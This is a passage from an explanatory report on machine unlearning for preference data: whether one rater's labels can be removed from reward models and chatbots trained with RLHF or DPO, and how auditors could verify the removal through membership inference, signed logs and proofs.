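In a larger test with a million photographs, the model could absorb more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, although its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The method keeps a running total of the possible error, and the model must be retrained when the total exceeds a limit. The average InstructGPT contractor produced roughly 5,000 to 30,000 comparisons, so one person's withdrawal could use up half of those 10,000 removals or exceed them. Removing all of a rater's labels in one step would save time, but the worst-case error would then grow with the square of the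 number of labels, instead of in proportion to it as it does when they are removed one at a time.

Removing unusual examples uses up more of the allowance. When the researchers removed images of handwritten digits, oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections and typical ones the smallest. By the same logic, the influence of a rater with unusual tastes would be harder to remove than that of a rater who usually agreed with everyone else.

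### Why the guarantee fails for a whole network

Developers usually train the whole network so that its features can adapt to the labels. The loss then has many local minima instead of a single minimum. Retraining without the rater might lead to a different minimum, but the Newton step uses only the gradient and curvature at the model's current parameters.

The curvature may also be zero in some directions, in which case H has no inverse, or negative, in which case the step can lead away from a minimum. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common fix, which is to add a constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the step stable but shorter. In the example, adding 10 to the curvature of 21.6 would stop the correction at a gap of 0.279, leaving nearly a third of the rater's effect in place.

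The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. A final layer with 4,096 features has a Hessian of about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. The Hessian of a network with eight billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Developers have to approximate it and then show how much error the approximation adds.

A developer cannot know how much noise would hide the error without a limit on its size. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that earlier guarantees for non-convex losses depend on a smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change. This constant is too hard to calculate for modern networks. The paper offers a certificate that does not depend on this constant. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, lists other attempts, including fine-tuning on the remaining data with added noise.

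*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests that its results could extend to some non-convex losses if removal leaves the best solution in the same valley of the loss. That condition may well hold when one rater among thousands leaves, but a developer would have to retrain the model to find out. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) states that certified guarantees do not transfer to language models in which training adjusts every parameter. A typical reward model is such a language model with a small extra layer, so a company that offers a rater a mathematical guarantee for its reward model should have to explain how it solved these problems.

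### Gradient ascent

Many developers use a simpler method that needs no Hessian. Training lowers the loss on each label, so gradient ascent tries to undo it by raising the loss on the rater's labels:

θ_new = θ + η · (the sum of ∇ℓ(d, θ) over the rater's labels d)

This is the Newton correction with H⁻¹ replaced by a step size η that the developer chooses. The remaining labels no longer affect the calculation, so nothing in it determines where to stop. With η at 0.01, four steps reduce the example's reward gap from 0.405 to 0.240. The fifth step overshoots the correct value of 0.223 and reaches 0.196. The tenth takes the gap below zero, so the reward model favours B even though 50 of the remaining 90 votes are for A. Further steps make this worse, because the gradient from each of the rater's labels grows as the model moves further from the rater's choice.

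A single gradient ascent step of the right length can work well. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that one step is enough for linear models and small two-layer networks under certain assumptions. In the example, an η of 1/21.6 would reproduce the Newton correction, but choosing that value requires calculating the curvature, which gradient ascent was supposed to avoid.

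Developers often try to prevent damage by training on the remaining labels at the same time, but this can subtract the rater's votes twice. Leaving out the rater's ten votes for A already reduces the count from 60–40 to 50–40. If the developer also raises the loss on those ten votes, with every label weighted equally, the effect is the same as training on a 40–40 count, and the gap falls to zero.

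Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that this combined method can be worse than doing nothing. In their simplified form of logistic regression, the removed examples closely resemble some that remain. Under certain conditions, retraining without the removed examples would move the model slightly, while the combined method moves it in the opposite direction. Something similar could happen when removing the data of a rater who, like nearly everyone else, preferred polite answers. Retraining without that data would barely change the model's preference for politeness, but gradient ascent would weaken it.

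A reward model that had never been trained on a rater's labels would still often predict that rater's choices correctly, as it would a stranger's. Training the model to contradict the rater therefore does not remove their influence. If the model gives unusually low scores to the answers the rater chose, someone could recover those choices by reversing its predictions. Lowering those scores also trains the model against the preferences of the remaining raters who made the same choices.

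Training a reward model to contradict labels makes more sense when the labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues do this to reduce a reward model's fit to misleading labels, then adjust the chatbot. They aim to improve bad answers, which is closer to removing a behaviour than to honouring one person's withdrawal of consent.

### How approximate methods compare with retraining

Hayes and colleagues tested whether an attacker could distinguish images a model had unlearned from images it had never trained on. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. For each classifier, they applied each unlearning method separately to 40 random sets of 200 images, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method.

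Before unlearning, attacks identified training images with over 78% accuracy, where 50% is chance. After unlearning with the two best methods, the accuracy of a common attack that applied the same rule to every image fell below 55%. But an attack tailored to each image had two to three times the common attack's advantage over chance. A method can therefore perform well on average and still fail to remove some people's data.

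The researchers also fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, which contained random strings, invented private details or false answers. They tried to remove one type at a time, either by gradient ascent or by further training on the rest. The tailored attack stayed at least 80% accurate except on the random strings. Further training made the strings hard to detect after two passes through the data, but by the tenth pass the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning, because the model's losses on the strings had become so extreme that they stood out again.

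Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared groups of 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones. Most unlearning attempts either changed the model too little or damaged it. Some succeeded, but removing 0.2% of the data without damage took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining. No attempt showed signs of removing the most influential examples. A rater with an unusually large effect on a reward model may be just as hard to remove.

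These experiments used image classifiers and text generators, so their percentages may not apply to reward models. The researchers also repeated the training data many times, with more than 80 passes for the images and 15 for PaLM 2, while developers often use only one pass for a reward model. A single pass should cause less memorisation and so leave less to remove. But reward models are also large networks, and it would be similarly hard to know when to stop gradient ascent.

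The order of training also affects the result of unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in different orders, then tried to remove the influence of the same safety dataset from each model. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the removed responses by 14.9 when that dataset came first in training, but by only 2.9 when it came last. The effect on the models' ability to solve school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20% with the order.

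Yu and colleagues prove, for a simpler linear model, that if two models learn the same data in different orders, gradient ascent on the removed data alone cannot make both match models retrained without that data, because it does not account for the order of training. Their result does not cover methods that also use the remaining data. A company that updates one reward model with each week's labels also trains in stages, so the same removal procedure could work differently for a rater who left last month and one who left last year.

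Unlearning can also create risks for raters who stay. In image tests by Hayes and colleagues, a method that combined gradient ascent with training on the remaining data made nearly 70% of the remaining examples easier to identify as training data. A company that used such a method to honour one rater's withdrawal could expose the choices of raters who had not withdrawn.

Comparing a model's versions before and after unlearning can also reveal what the company removed. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that uses both versions to reconstruct deleted text. When the developer used negative preference optimisation, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, the attack recovered 51.25% of the deleted samples exactly with access to the models' weights and 27.5% without it. When the developer retrained the model instead, the attack still recovered 5%.

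A rater who only chose between responses wrote no text that could be recovered, but their choices may still be exposed if a developer publishes the reward model both before and after removing their data. Someone could look for pairs of responses whose scores changed sharply and guess that the departed rater had judged them. Random differences between training runs would hide small changes, and removing several raters at once would make it harder to link a change to any one of them.

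## Can one rater's influence be removed from the chatbot trained with that reward model?

Correcting a reward model doesn't change a chatbot already trained with the old version, so users keep getting the answers that the old scores made likely. To remove the rater's influence, the company also has to change the chatbot itself, and the way reinforcement learning uses labels makes this harder.

### No label to delete

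Any record the company keeps of the reinforcement-learning stage lists prompts, answers and scores, not the rater's labels. Those labels may have shifted every score slightly, but the company cannot tell from the record how much they changed any one score. It therefore cannot remove the rater's influence by deleting particular rows and rerunning the training.

According to *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), researchers understand unlearning far less well for reinforcement learning than for ordinary supervised learning. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) provides one strong theoretical result, an algorithm that can delete a user so completely that its output has the same distribution as if the user had never interacted with it. Deletion is expected to take a fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation needed for full retraining, where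 T is the number of training episodes and ρ limits how much one user can change the distribution of outputs. With a million episodes and ρ at 0.01, that is about 4%. Lowering ρ reduces the computation needed for deletion but makes the algorithm learn less well.

Their algorithm works on tabular problems, where a program can keep a separate entry for every situation it might face. For a chatbot, the situation is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token texts, too many to give each its own entry, so the method doesn't work for chatbots.

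Direct preference optimisation is the exception, because it trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The company can delete the rater's comparisons and rerun the training from the starting model. In the earlier example, where one rater gave ten of 100 labels, this would reduce the chatbot's odds for answer A from 58:1 to 9:1.

Shortcuts designed for unlearning text don't suit comparisons well. *SIMU* (2025) explains that negative preference optimisation, for instance, applies DPO's loss only to negative examples. This makes unwanted answers less likely, but a withdrawn comparison doesn't contain an unwanted answer. The company needs to lower the odds for A to 9 to 1, and a method that simply suppresses A isn't designed to stop there.

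### Rerun, continue or wait

A company that used reinforcement learning can return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before that stage and repeat the stage with the corrected reward model. The old scores then don't affect the result, but the company must repeat everything it did afterwards, such as safety training. If it used an older reward model to select the fine-tuning examples, as Meta did, it must return to a checkpoint from before fine-tuning.

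It is cheaper to keep training the existing chatbot towards the corrected scores. Whether this leads to the same place depends on a detail of the training objective, the penalty for drifting. If the penalty measures drift from the original starting model π₀, the best policy is the same as in a rerun. A cautious developer might instead measure drift from the chatbot now in service, to avoid unwanted changes. The old policy then takes the place of π₀ in the formula for the best policy, and the old rewards stay in the result:

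π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (r_old(x, y) + r_new(x, y)) / β )

In the example, the odds for A would rise to 537 to 1, so trying to remove the rater's influence would make the chatbot favour the rater's choice far more strongly. The developer could avoid this by rewarding only the change in scores, r_new − r_old, which makes the old rewards cancel.

| What the company does | Odds for A after full training | What it needs |
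|---|---|---|
| Reruns reinforcement learning from the earlier checkpoint | 9 to 1 | The checkpoint, and a repeat of all later training |
| Continues, measuring drift from the original starting model | 9 to 1 | The starting model |
| Continues, measuring drift from the current chatbot | 537 to 1 | Only the current chatbot |
| Continues from the current chatbot, rewarding only the change in scores | 9 to 1 | Both reward models |
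| Leaves the chatbot until it replaces it | 58 to 1 | Nothing |

These figures assume that training runs to completion, which it seldom does. The algorithm learns about answer B mostly when the chatbot gives it, and the existing chatbot gives it only once in 59 tries, while a rerun begins with a model that gives it half the time. Continued training of the existing chatbot would therefore probably stop before removing all of the rater's influence.

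An experiment with a simulated robot supports this. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) trained the robot on corrections from several users in turn, then removed one user and continued training with the rest. The removed user had taught the robot to go through one of two gaps in a wall, and everyone else preferred the other gap. The habit shrank to 15% of its original size and stayed there, because training kept reusing the removed user's stored corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections as well, the habit shrank to 2%. Presumably a habit that the others didn't mind would have lasted longer.

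Leaving the chatbot unchanged takes no work, but the rater's influence can pass to later chatbots. If the next chatbot starts from the current one, its initial weights will have been shaped by the old reward model's scores, even if the company has since corrected that model.

### Correcting a chatbot's bad answers

Liu and colleagues tried continued training on real language models, aiming to improve bad answers. They used 112,000 training examples from Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons for dialogue, and a dataset of 92,900 for summarising online posts. The chatbots were small, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The baselines were these chatbots after training with PPO or ReMax, two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

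Each chatbot then answered 500 prompts that the researchers had held back. A public reward model scored the answers, and people judged a sample of 50 to set the threshold below which a score was too low. Between 24% and 29% of the answers fell below it.

For each bad answer, the researchers looked for the labels that had caused it. They represented each label as the difference between the features of its chosen and rejected answers, φ(chosen) − φ(rejected). Starting with the labels closest to the bad answer's features, they added more until a weighted average of these differences matched those features, or came as near as the data allowed. When a chatbot suggested soft leggings for a job interview at a coffee shop, the search led to a comparison in which someone wanted casual clothes and the rater had preferred an answer recommending leggings. The rater's choice was sensible, but the reward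 model had applied it to the wrong situation.

The researchers used gradient ascent to unlearn these labels, about 2% of the total, from the reward model. They then trained the chatbot to maximise

average of r_unlearned(x, y) on the badly answered prompts − β̄ · (divergence from the current chatbot on the other prompts)

The correction took about 3% as much data as the original reinforcement learning. On new dialogue prompts, judges had preferred the baseline chatbots' answers to the starting model's 67–71% of the time. After the correction, that rate rose to 76–80%. For summaries, it rose from 63–71% to 73–80%.

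The corrected chatbots also won 69% to 81% of direct comparisons with the baselines on the prompts that had gone badly, and 62% to 79% on all 500. Without the divergence penalty, they won 83% to 92% on the badly handled prompts but only 32% to 51% on all 500, so they had become worse at the rest.

One of the two judges was the same public reward model that had been used to pick out the bad answers, so it could be expected to score the corrections highly. The gains were similar when GPT-4 was the judge.

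The experiment shows that a developer can carry a correction from the reward model to the chatbot with modest effort, and that 2% of the labels, close to the average InstructGPT contractor's share, is enough to make a noticeable difference. It does not show that the labels' influence is gone, because the researchers never trained a chatbot without those labels to compare with the corrected one. Their win rates measure quality, which is a poor test of removal because removing a good rater's influence should make the chatbot slightly worse.

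A company would also have to change the method before using it for a withdrawal. The method selects labels by the answers they led to, regardless of who gave them, but a withdrawal covers all of one person's labels, good and bad. The penalty holds the chatbot to its old behaviour wherever that behaviour was satisfactory, which preserves any influence the rater had there. Liu and colleagues decided against retraining partly because it would remove the labels' influence from the whole policy, including where it helped, but a rater who withdraws is asking for that complete removal.

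Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, also use unlearning to improve a model's behaviour. They found that unlearning a single example barely changed the model's parameters, so they tested groups of 32 undesirable examples on a LLaMA 2 model. Unlearning some groups improved the model's behaviour but unlearning others made it worse, so a company that honours withdrawals can't count on its chatbot improving.

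### The order of training

A finished chatbot has usually been through several stages of training, so the result of gradient ascent can depend on their order, as Yu and colleagues found. The reason is that gradient ascent pushes a model harder the further it already is from the removed data. In their linear model, training in two different orders leaves a small gap, Δ₀, between the two sets of weights. Gradient ascent widens the gap, and after t steps it is

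Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where I leaves the gap unchanged and M depends on the step size and the removed data. If each step widens the gap by 10%, it is almost 11 times as large after 25 steps.

The language models tested also diverged within a few steps, even though language models are not linear. Some pairs had given almost identical predictions before unlearning, on both the data to be removed and the remaining data, so a developer can't rule out the problem by testing the chatbot beforehand.

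In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the data to be removed had come last in training. This puts a rater who withdraws soon after a training run at a disadvantage if the company relies on a quick correction. But removing that rater by rerunning the training takes the least computation, because few later stages have to be repeated.

Training order can also affect how deeply a model forgets. Yu and colleagues taught a three-billion-parameter model two differently worded unsafe replies to each of 40 prompts, then made it unlearn one wording. For four of the six training orders, only that wording became less likely. By analogy, a chatbot might stop favouring the exact answers a rater chose but still favour similar ones.

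The order of training is a serious obstacle for someone who has only the finished weights and the rater's labels. It is less of an obstacle for the developer, which can log each stage and repeat the stages in order without the rater's data.

Pathak and Krishna tested this on their robot, comparing each result with a robot never trained by the removed user. When users corrected the robot by taking over the controls, repeating the remaining sessions in their original order produced a robot as close to the comparison robot as random variation between training runs allowed. Pooling the remaining corrections and training on them once produced a robot about 30% further away than random variation would explain. Repeating the sessions in shuffled order also gave a worse match than repeating them in the original order.

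If a company retrains by pooling the remaining labels, its chatbot may therefore differ from the one it would have built had the rater never taken part, for reasons unrelated to the rater. The robot had a tiny neural network and three scripted users, so the size of its error is weak evidence about chatbots, but chatbot developers also train in stages and could make the same kind of error.

### What later raters never saw

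Even a perfect replay uses labels that other raters gave after the withdrawn rater had helped shape the chatbot. Companies commonly ask the next group of raters to compare answers from the current chatbot, so the withdrawn rater affected which answers those raters compared.

Suppose the company draws pairs of answers from the chatbot in the example and sends a pair to a rater whenever the two answers differ. The chatbot gives A about 98.3% of the time, so about 3% of pairs contain both A and B. Without the withdrawn rater's ten labels, it would have given A about 90.3% of the time, and about 18% of pairs would have contained both. Later raters would then have had more than five times as many chances to vote for B. Deleting the ten labels does not add the comparisons those raters never saw.

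The effect is stronger when a later person's contribution includes some of the model's own output. In the robot experiment, some users nudged the robot instead of taking over, and the recorded correction was a mixture:

recorded action = (1 − α) · robot's action + α · user's preferred action

When α was 0.3, the robot's own action made up 70% of each correction, and the removed user had helped shape that action. For values of α from 0.2 to 0.6, even replaying the sessions in order left the robot further from the right result than chance would explain. Rebuilding the corrections from the log helped only partly, because the removed user had also changed which situations the other users encountered.

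When a rater edits a chatbot's answer, as Meta's annotators did, much of the text may still be the chatbot's, as with the user who nudges. This is less of a problem for a preference label, because the rater makes the choice even if the chatbot wrote both answers.

Formal definitions of unlearning mostly don't require the company to delete the later labels too. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) allows for people who add or delete data in response to a published model, but its benchmark is a model retrained on the current dataset. That dataset includes the later labels, however they came about.

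*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that such a benchmark can miss a leak of deleted data. In its example, a "model" is the sum of everyone's numbers. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves, and otherwise everyone with a positive number leaves. The numbers −2, −1 and 2 add up to −1, so −2 and −1 are deleted and the retrained model is 2. If the middle number is 1 instead, the sum is 1, so 1 and 2 are deleted and the retrained model is −2. Anyone who knows the rule for who leaves can work out from the retrained model whether the deleted middle number was −1 or 1, even though the company retrained perfectly.

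One rater's labels might tip the chatbot towards an answer that other raters dislike, and those raters might leave in protest. If the first rater then withdraws too, a model retrained on the remaining labels is still affected by the departures that the first rater's labels caused.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, propose a standard under which, after a deletion, the company's systems may depend on the person's data only where that data has already affected other people. In their example, Bob copies Alice's posts on a public bulletin board. If Alice then deletes her account, the board must remove her posts but may keep Bob's copies.

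This seems the right standard for later labels. The people who gave them did not withdraw, and their labels accurately record which of the answers they saw they preferred. Deleting those labels would discard other people's work, and those raters can't now judge the answers that a different chatbot would have written. Pathak and Krishna could have their users do this only because the users were programs. But a company that follows this standard can't truthfully tell a rater who withdrew that its chatbot is now what it would have been without their labels. It could reduce the remaining effect by collecting new comparisons of the corrected chatbot's answers.

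### Models in the dark

Other models may already depend on the chatbot by the time the rater withdraws. A customer may have fine-tuned it, another developer may have trained a model on its answers, and the company may have used it to label data. Grasshoff and colleagues call derived models that nobody can properly trace "models in the dark", after a Persian expression for unseen contributors. Companies in these supply chains typically know little about anyone beyond their direct suppliers and customers.

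How widely the company can roll out a correction depends on how it distributed the chatbot. If it only offers the chatbot as an online service, it can replace the model in one place. If it gave the weights to selected customers, it can send them a new version, though each copy may be many gigabytes.

Once a company publishes the chatbot's weights, it has almost no control over the copies. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and Meta can't contact everyone who has a copy. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, like the one in ordinary software, but they acknowledge it would use a lot of bandwidth and be hard to enforce. Someone who prefers the old version could presumably switch the updates off.

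Delivering a new version of the chatbot would not correct models derived from the old one. A hospital that fine-tuned the old chatbot on its own documents would have to repeat that work on the new one. A developer that trained a model on the old chatbot's answers would have to collect new answers and train again. Neither has any record of the rater, and they may not know that the chatbot changed because somebody withdrew consent.

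A rater's influence can also return through machine-made data. A company might remove the rater's labels, retrain its reward model and chatbot, and then buy preference labels that someone generated with the old chatbot. Training on them would bring back part of the rater's influence, and they would carry no identifier that the company could search for.

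## Can anyone verify that the influence has been removed?

A company might tell a rater that it has removed the influence of their labels from its reward model and chatbot. The rater can do little to check this, because they usually cannot query the reward model and may have no record of the answers they compared. They can talk to the chatbot, but its answers change between versions for many reasons besides the removal of one rater's labels.

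Some services reveal a little more because they generate several answers to each prompt and show only the one the reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) argues that every selection leaks information about the preference data, because a small shift in the scores can change which answer is shown. To use this leak, a rater would have to send a great many prompts and know how often each answer would have been shown without their labels.

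An outside auditor can check much more if the company hands over the model weights, the training records and the labels. The company already has all of these, but it has a reason to report success. Grasshoff and colleagues find no standard way to verify approximate unlearning. They also doubt how far the law can compel a company to look for one person in its model, given Article 11 of the GDPR and the risk that such a search would expose other people's data.

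### Membership inference

The usual test is membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classifiers trained by commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) illustrates it with a simple version that relies on one observation: training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so an example with an unusually low loss was probably one of them. For a preference label and a reward model, the test would go like this:

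1. Calculate the reward model's loss on the label.
2. Estimate what the loss would be if the developer had never used the label, for example by training similar models without it.
3. If the actual loss is lower than the estimate by more than a set threshold, conclude that the developer used the label.

A strict threshold misses many labels that the developer did use, and a loose one flags labels that the developer didn't use. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC. It is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training record as more likely to have been used than a randomly chosen unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

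Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, adapted the test to chatbots. They compare the trained chatbot π with a reference model π₀, ideally the one it started from, and calculate

score = π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)

A high score means that training raised the probability of the chosen answer much more than that of the rejected one. They applied the test to chatbots trained by DPO and by PPO, which relies on a reward model. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used the same test on the OpenAssistant volunteers' preferences. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) used a version of it on 1,000 of Anthropic's comparisons.

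| Study | Model | Preference data | AUC after PPO | AUC after DPO | Estimated detection rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Stack Exchange answers | 0.52 | 0.93 | 41% |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-2 | Film reviews | 0.55 | 0.77 | 10% |
| Feng and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 0.51 | 0.56 | 2% |
| *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis* | Qwen-3-4B | OpenAssistant | not tested | 0.74 | 8% |
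| *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis* | Gemma-2-2B | OpenAssistant | not tested | 0.65 | 4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Anthropic | not tested | 0.80 | 13% |

The last column roughly estimates how many training records the test would detect if the auditor accepted false alarms on 1% of unused records. It assumes that the scores of training and unused records follow bell curves of equal width. A measured result from a different setting suggests that the estimates are reasonable. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) describes a test for documents in a chatbot's prompts. The test had an AUC of 0.74 and detected 9% of those documents at a 1% false-alarm rate.

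These tests look for a whole record, including the prompt and both answers. If another rater judged the same pair the same way, a test could still come out positive after the company removed the first rater's label. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) instead tests whether an attacker who knows both answers can guess which one the rater preferred. The researchers measure how much DPO improves those guesses on training pairs, then subtract the improvement on unseen pairs, which comes from learning people's general tastes. After ordinary DPO, the difference was 7 to 10 percentage points. This reveals only a little about any one choice, but it shows that the model retains something about particular labels.

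### What a test result can establish

A negative result may only mean that the test is weak. The preference data affected the PPO chatbots, whose answers scored better after training, yet the test did little better than guessing. An auditor who ran it on such a chatbot before any removal would have found almost nothing, so finding nothing after an attempted removal is no evidence that the influence is gone.

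*From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the final answer, so tests for familiarity with the worked solution found a much fainter trace than after ordinary fine-tuning. A better test can also find traces that others miss. *Leaky Students* (2026) introduces a test for models that learn from another model's feedback on their own writing. The test examines the text a model generates, and it outperformed every existing test the researchers tried on 15 models.

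The score can fall even when no data has been removed. Yang and colleagues kept the original 1,000 comparisons in the training pool and added made-up ones that taught the model not to disclose private identifiers. The AUC dropped from 0.80 to around 0.6. The drop varied across types of data, and each test set had at most 100 training records, but a company could clearly improve its test result by adding data without removing any.

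A positive result has a different weakness, which Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) describe in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To make a convincing case that a company used their data, a person has to show that the test would rarely come out positive otherwise. That requires knowing how models trained without the data behave. Outsiders cannot train such models, because they don't know the rest of the training set and could not afford to retrain a large commercial model.

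Running the test on other data that the company certainly never used does not solve this. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that never trained on a particular text still has a loss of zero on it half the time, by chance, and a loss of one on every other unused text. A test that treats low loss as a sign of training would make no errors on the other texts but would wrongly flag this one half the time. Unused data also tends to be newer than the training data, so the two differ in ways unrelated to membership.

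Testing all of a rater's labels together gives stronger evidence than testing them one at a time, but the result still depends on the false alarm rate for that particular rater. Suppose a rater gave 500 labels, and the test normally flags 8% of used labels and 1% of unused ones. It should flag about 40 of the rater's labels if the company still uses them and about five if it doesn't. But if the rater judged easy questions or usually agreed with everyone else, the test might flag 8% of their labels even when they are unused, and 40 flags would then not show whether the company still uses them.

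An auditor with the company's cooperation can measure the test's false-alarm rate, at least for a reward model. At the earlier estimate of about $10 per training run, the auditor could train 300 models without the rater's labels for about $3,000. If the test was negative for all of them, the auditor could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below about 1%. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the rater, who has the least access.

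### The same weights from different labels

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's weights cannot show whether a company used someone's data, because training with or without the data can produce the same weights. They compare training to building a castle from Lego blocks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a block back and another has lent an identical one that is still in the box, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone.

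The same thing can happen in the earlier 100-comparison example, where the reward gap is 0.405. Removing the rater's ten votes for A leaves 50 votes for A and 40 against. Training on 48 of those 50 and 32 of those 40 gives a gap of ln(48/32), which is again 0.405. The company could therefore leave its model unchanged and truthfully say that the other raters' labels alone would produce it.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only the process that produced the model. Their argument rules out proof from the weights alone, but an auditor who also knows the full dataset and the training procedure has more evidence. That auditor would ask why the company had left out ten labels from raters who never withdrew.

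They also show how a company could fake a record of that process. Networks learn in steps, each of which averages the pulls of a batch of examples. For a batch of b randomly drawn examples, the chance that this average differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most

σ² / (b · ε²)

where σ² measures how much the pulls of single examples vary. In large batches the averages are therefore nearly alike. A company could search for a batch that omits the withdrawn data but moves the weights almost identically, and write that batch into its training log. When the researchers tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, the forged steps missed the real weights by only about one part in a million in the best cases, measured as the distance between the two sets of weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers the related question of how a model's owner could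 contest a positive membership test.

### Would a forged log pass in practice?

An auditor can check a training log by repeating some of its steps and comparing the results with the saved weights. Small differences are normal, because graphics chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. A forged log will pass this check only if its errors are small enough to be mistaken for these differences.

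In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error in four networks with between 1,600 and 5.7 million parameters. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest normal difference at two common levels of numerical precision. In bfloat16, a less precise format that developers often use for large language models, they were about 100 times the largest normal difference. The forger came closest to succeeding when replacing a single example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16, where some errors were no larger than normal differences. But the forger has to replace the example every time it appears in training, and the errors varied widely from one appearance to the next.

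Different hardware makes detection harder. In one test with the chips' automatic tuning switched off, repeating a training step on the same chip gave identical weights, but repeating it on a different chip gave a difference of about one in a million. An auditor who required an exact match would therefore have rejected an accurate log.

These results suggest that a prolific rater's labels would be hard to hide. If a rater gave 4% of the labels and each batch holds 100, about 98% of batches would contain at least one of that rater's labels, and the company would have to forge nearly the whole log. Labels from a typical PRISM participant, who gave 0.07% of the scores, would appear in only about 7% of batches. The forged errors were also smallest for examples that the model already predicted well, so the labels of a rater who usually agreed with everyone else would be easier to hide than those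 of a rater who often dissented.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that only a tiny part of all possible data can imitate a given training step. A forger would therefore have to use unusual examples, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests.

That reasoning applies better to photographs than to preference labels. If two raters choose the same answer from the same pair, their records differ only in the rater's code, which an ordinary reward model isn't trained on. A company could therefore replace "rater 4417" with "rater 4418" in the log without changing the training data. Every training step would still reproduce, so checking the arithmetic could not reveal the swap.

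### Signed logs, secure hardware and proofs

Signatures made early enough can close that gap. When collecting each label, the vendor could digitally sign it together with the rater's code. Before each training run, the company could give an auditor a short cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of labels and codes. If the company later changed a code, the list would no longer match the fingerprint. The auditor would still have to repeat some of the training steps to confirm that the company had used that list. One copy of an eight-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 occupies about 16 gigabytes, so a company would probably save the weights at only some steps.

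With secure hardware, the auditor would not have to repeat the training. Some processors can run a program in protected memory and sign a statement of which program they ran and on what data. This should take much less computation than a mathematical proof, because the processor does the training only once. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken several such protections.

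A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for such trust by letting a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the labels or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this idea to unlearning and adds defences against two published ways of forging batches. But such proofs generally take far more computation than the calculation they certify. If a proof took 1,000 times as much, proving the $10 training run would cost $10,000, and proving a run on Skywork's 26 million pairs would cost millions. Researchers have mostly demonstrated proofs of training on networks far smaller than a chatbot.

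Secure hardware and proofs can both show that a program trained a model on a particular list of labels, but not that the list is accurate, so verification still depends on the vendor's records.

### Comparing with a retrained model

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that unlearning generally can't be audited when it is defined by comparison with a retrained model, because nobody has that model. For a reward model, though, an auditor can often afford to train one group of models with the rater's labels and another without them, then check which group the company's corrected model resembles. Training 20 models in each group would cost about $400 in total. If the two groups' scores are indistinguishable, the auditor can't tell whether the removal worked, but the rater's labels also had no effect that the comparison could measure.

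An auditor can also test the unlearning method itself. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) set aside some batches of data and randomly choose half of them. They train a model on the chosen half along with the rest of the data, then apply the unlearning method to that half. The auditor is given only the finished model and guesses which batches were used in training and then unlearned, and which were never used. If the method works, the guesses should be right about half the time.

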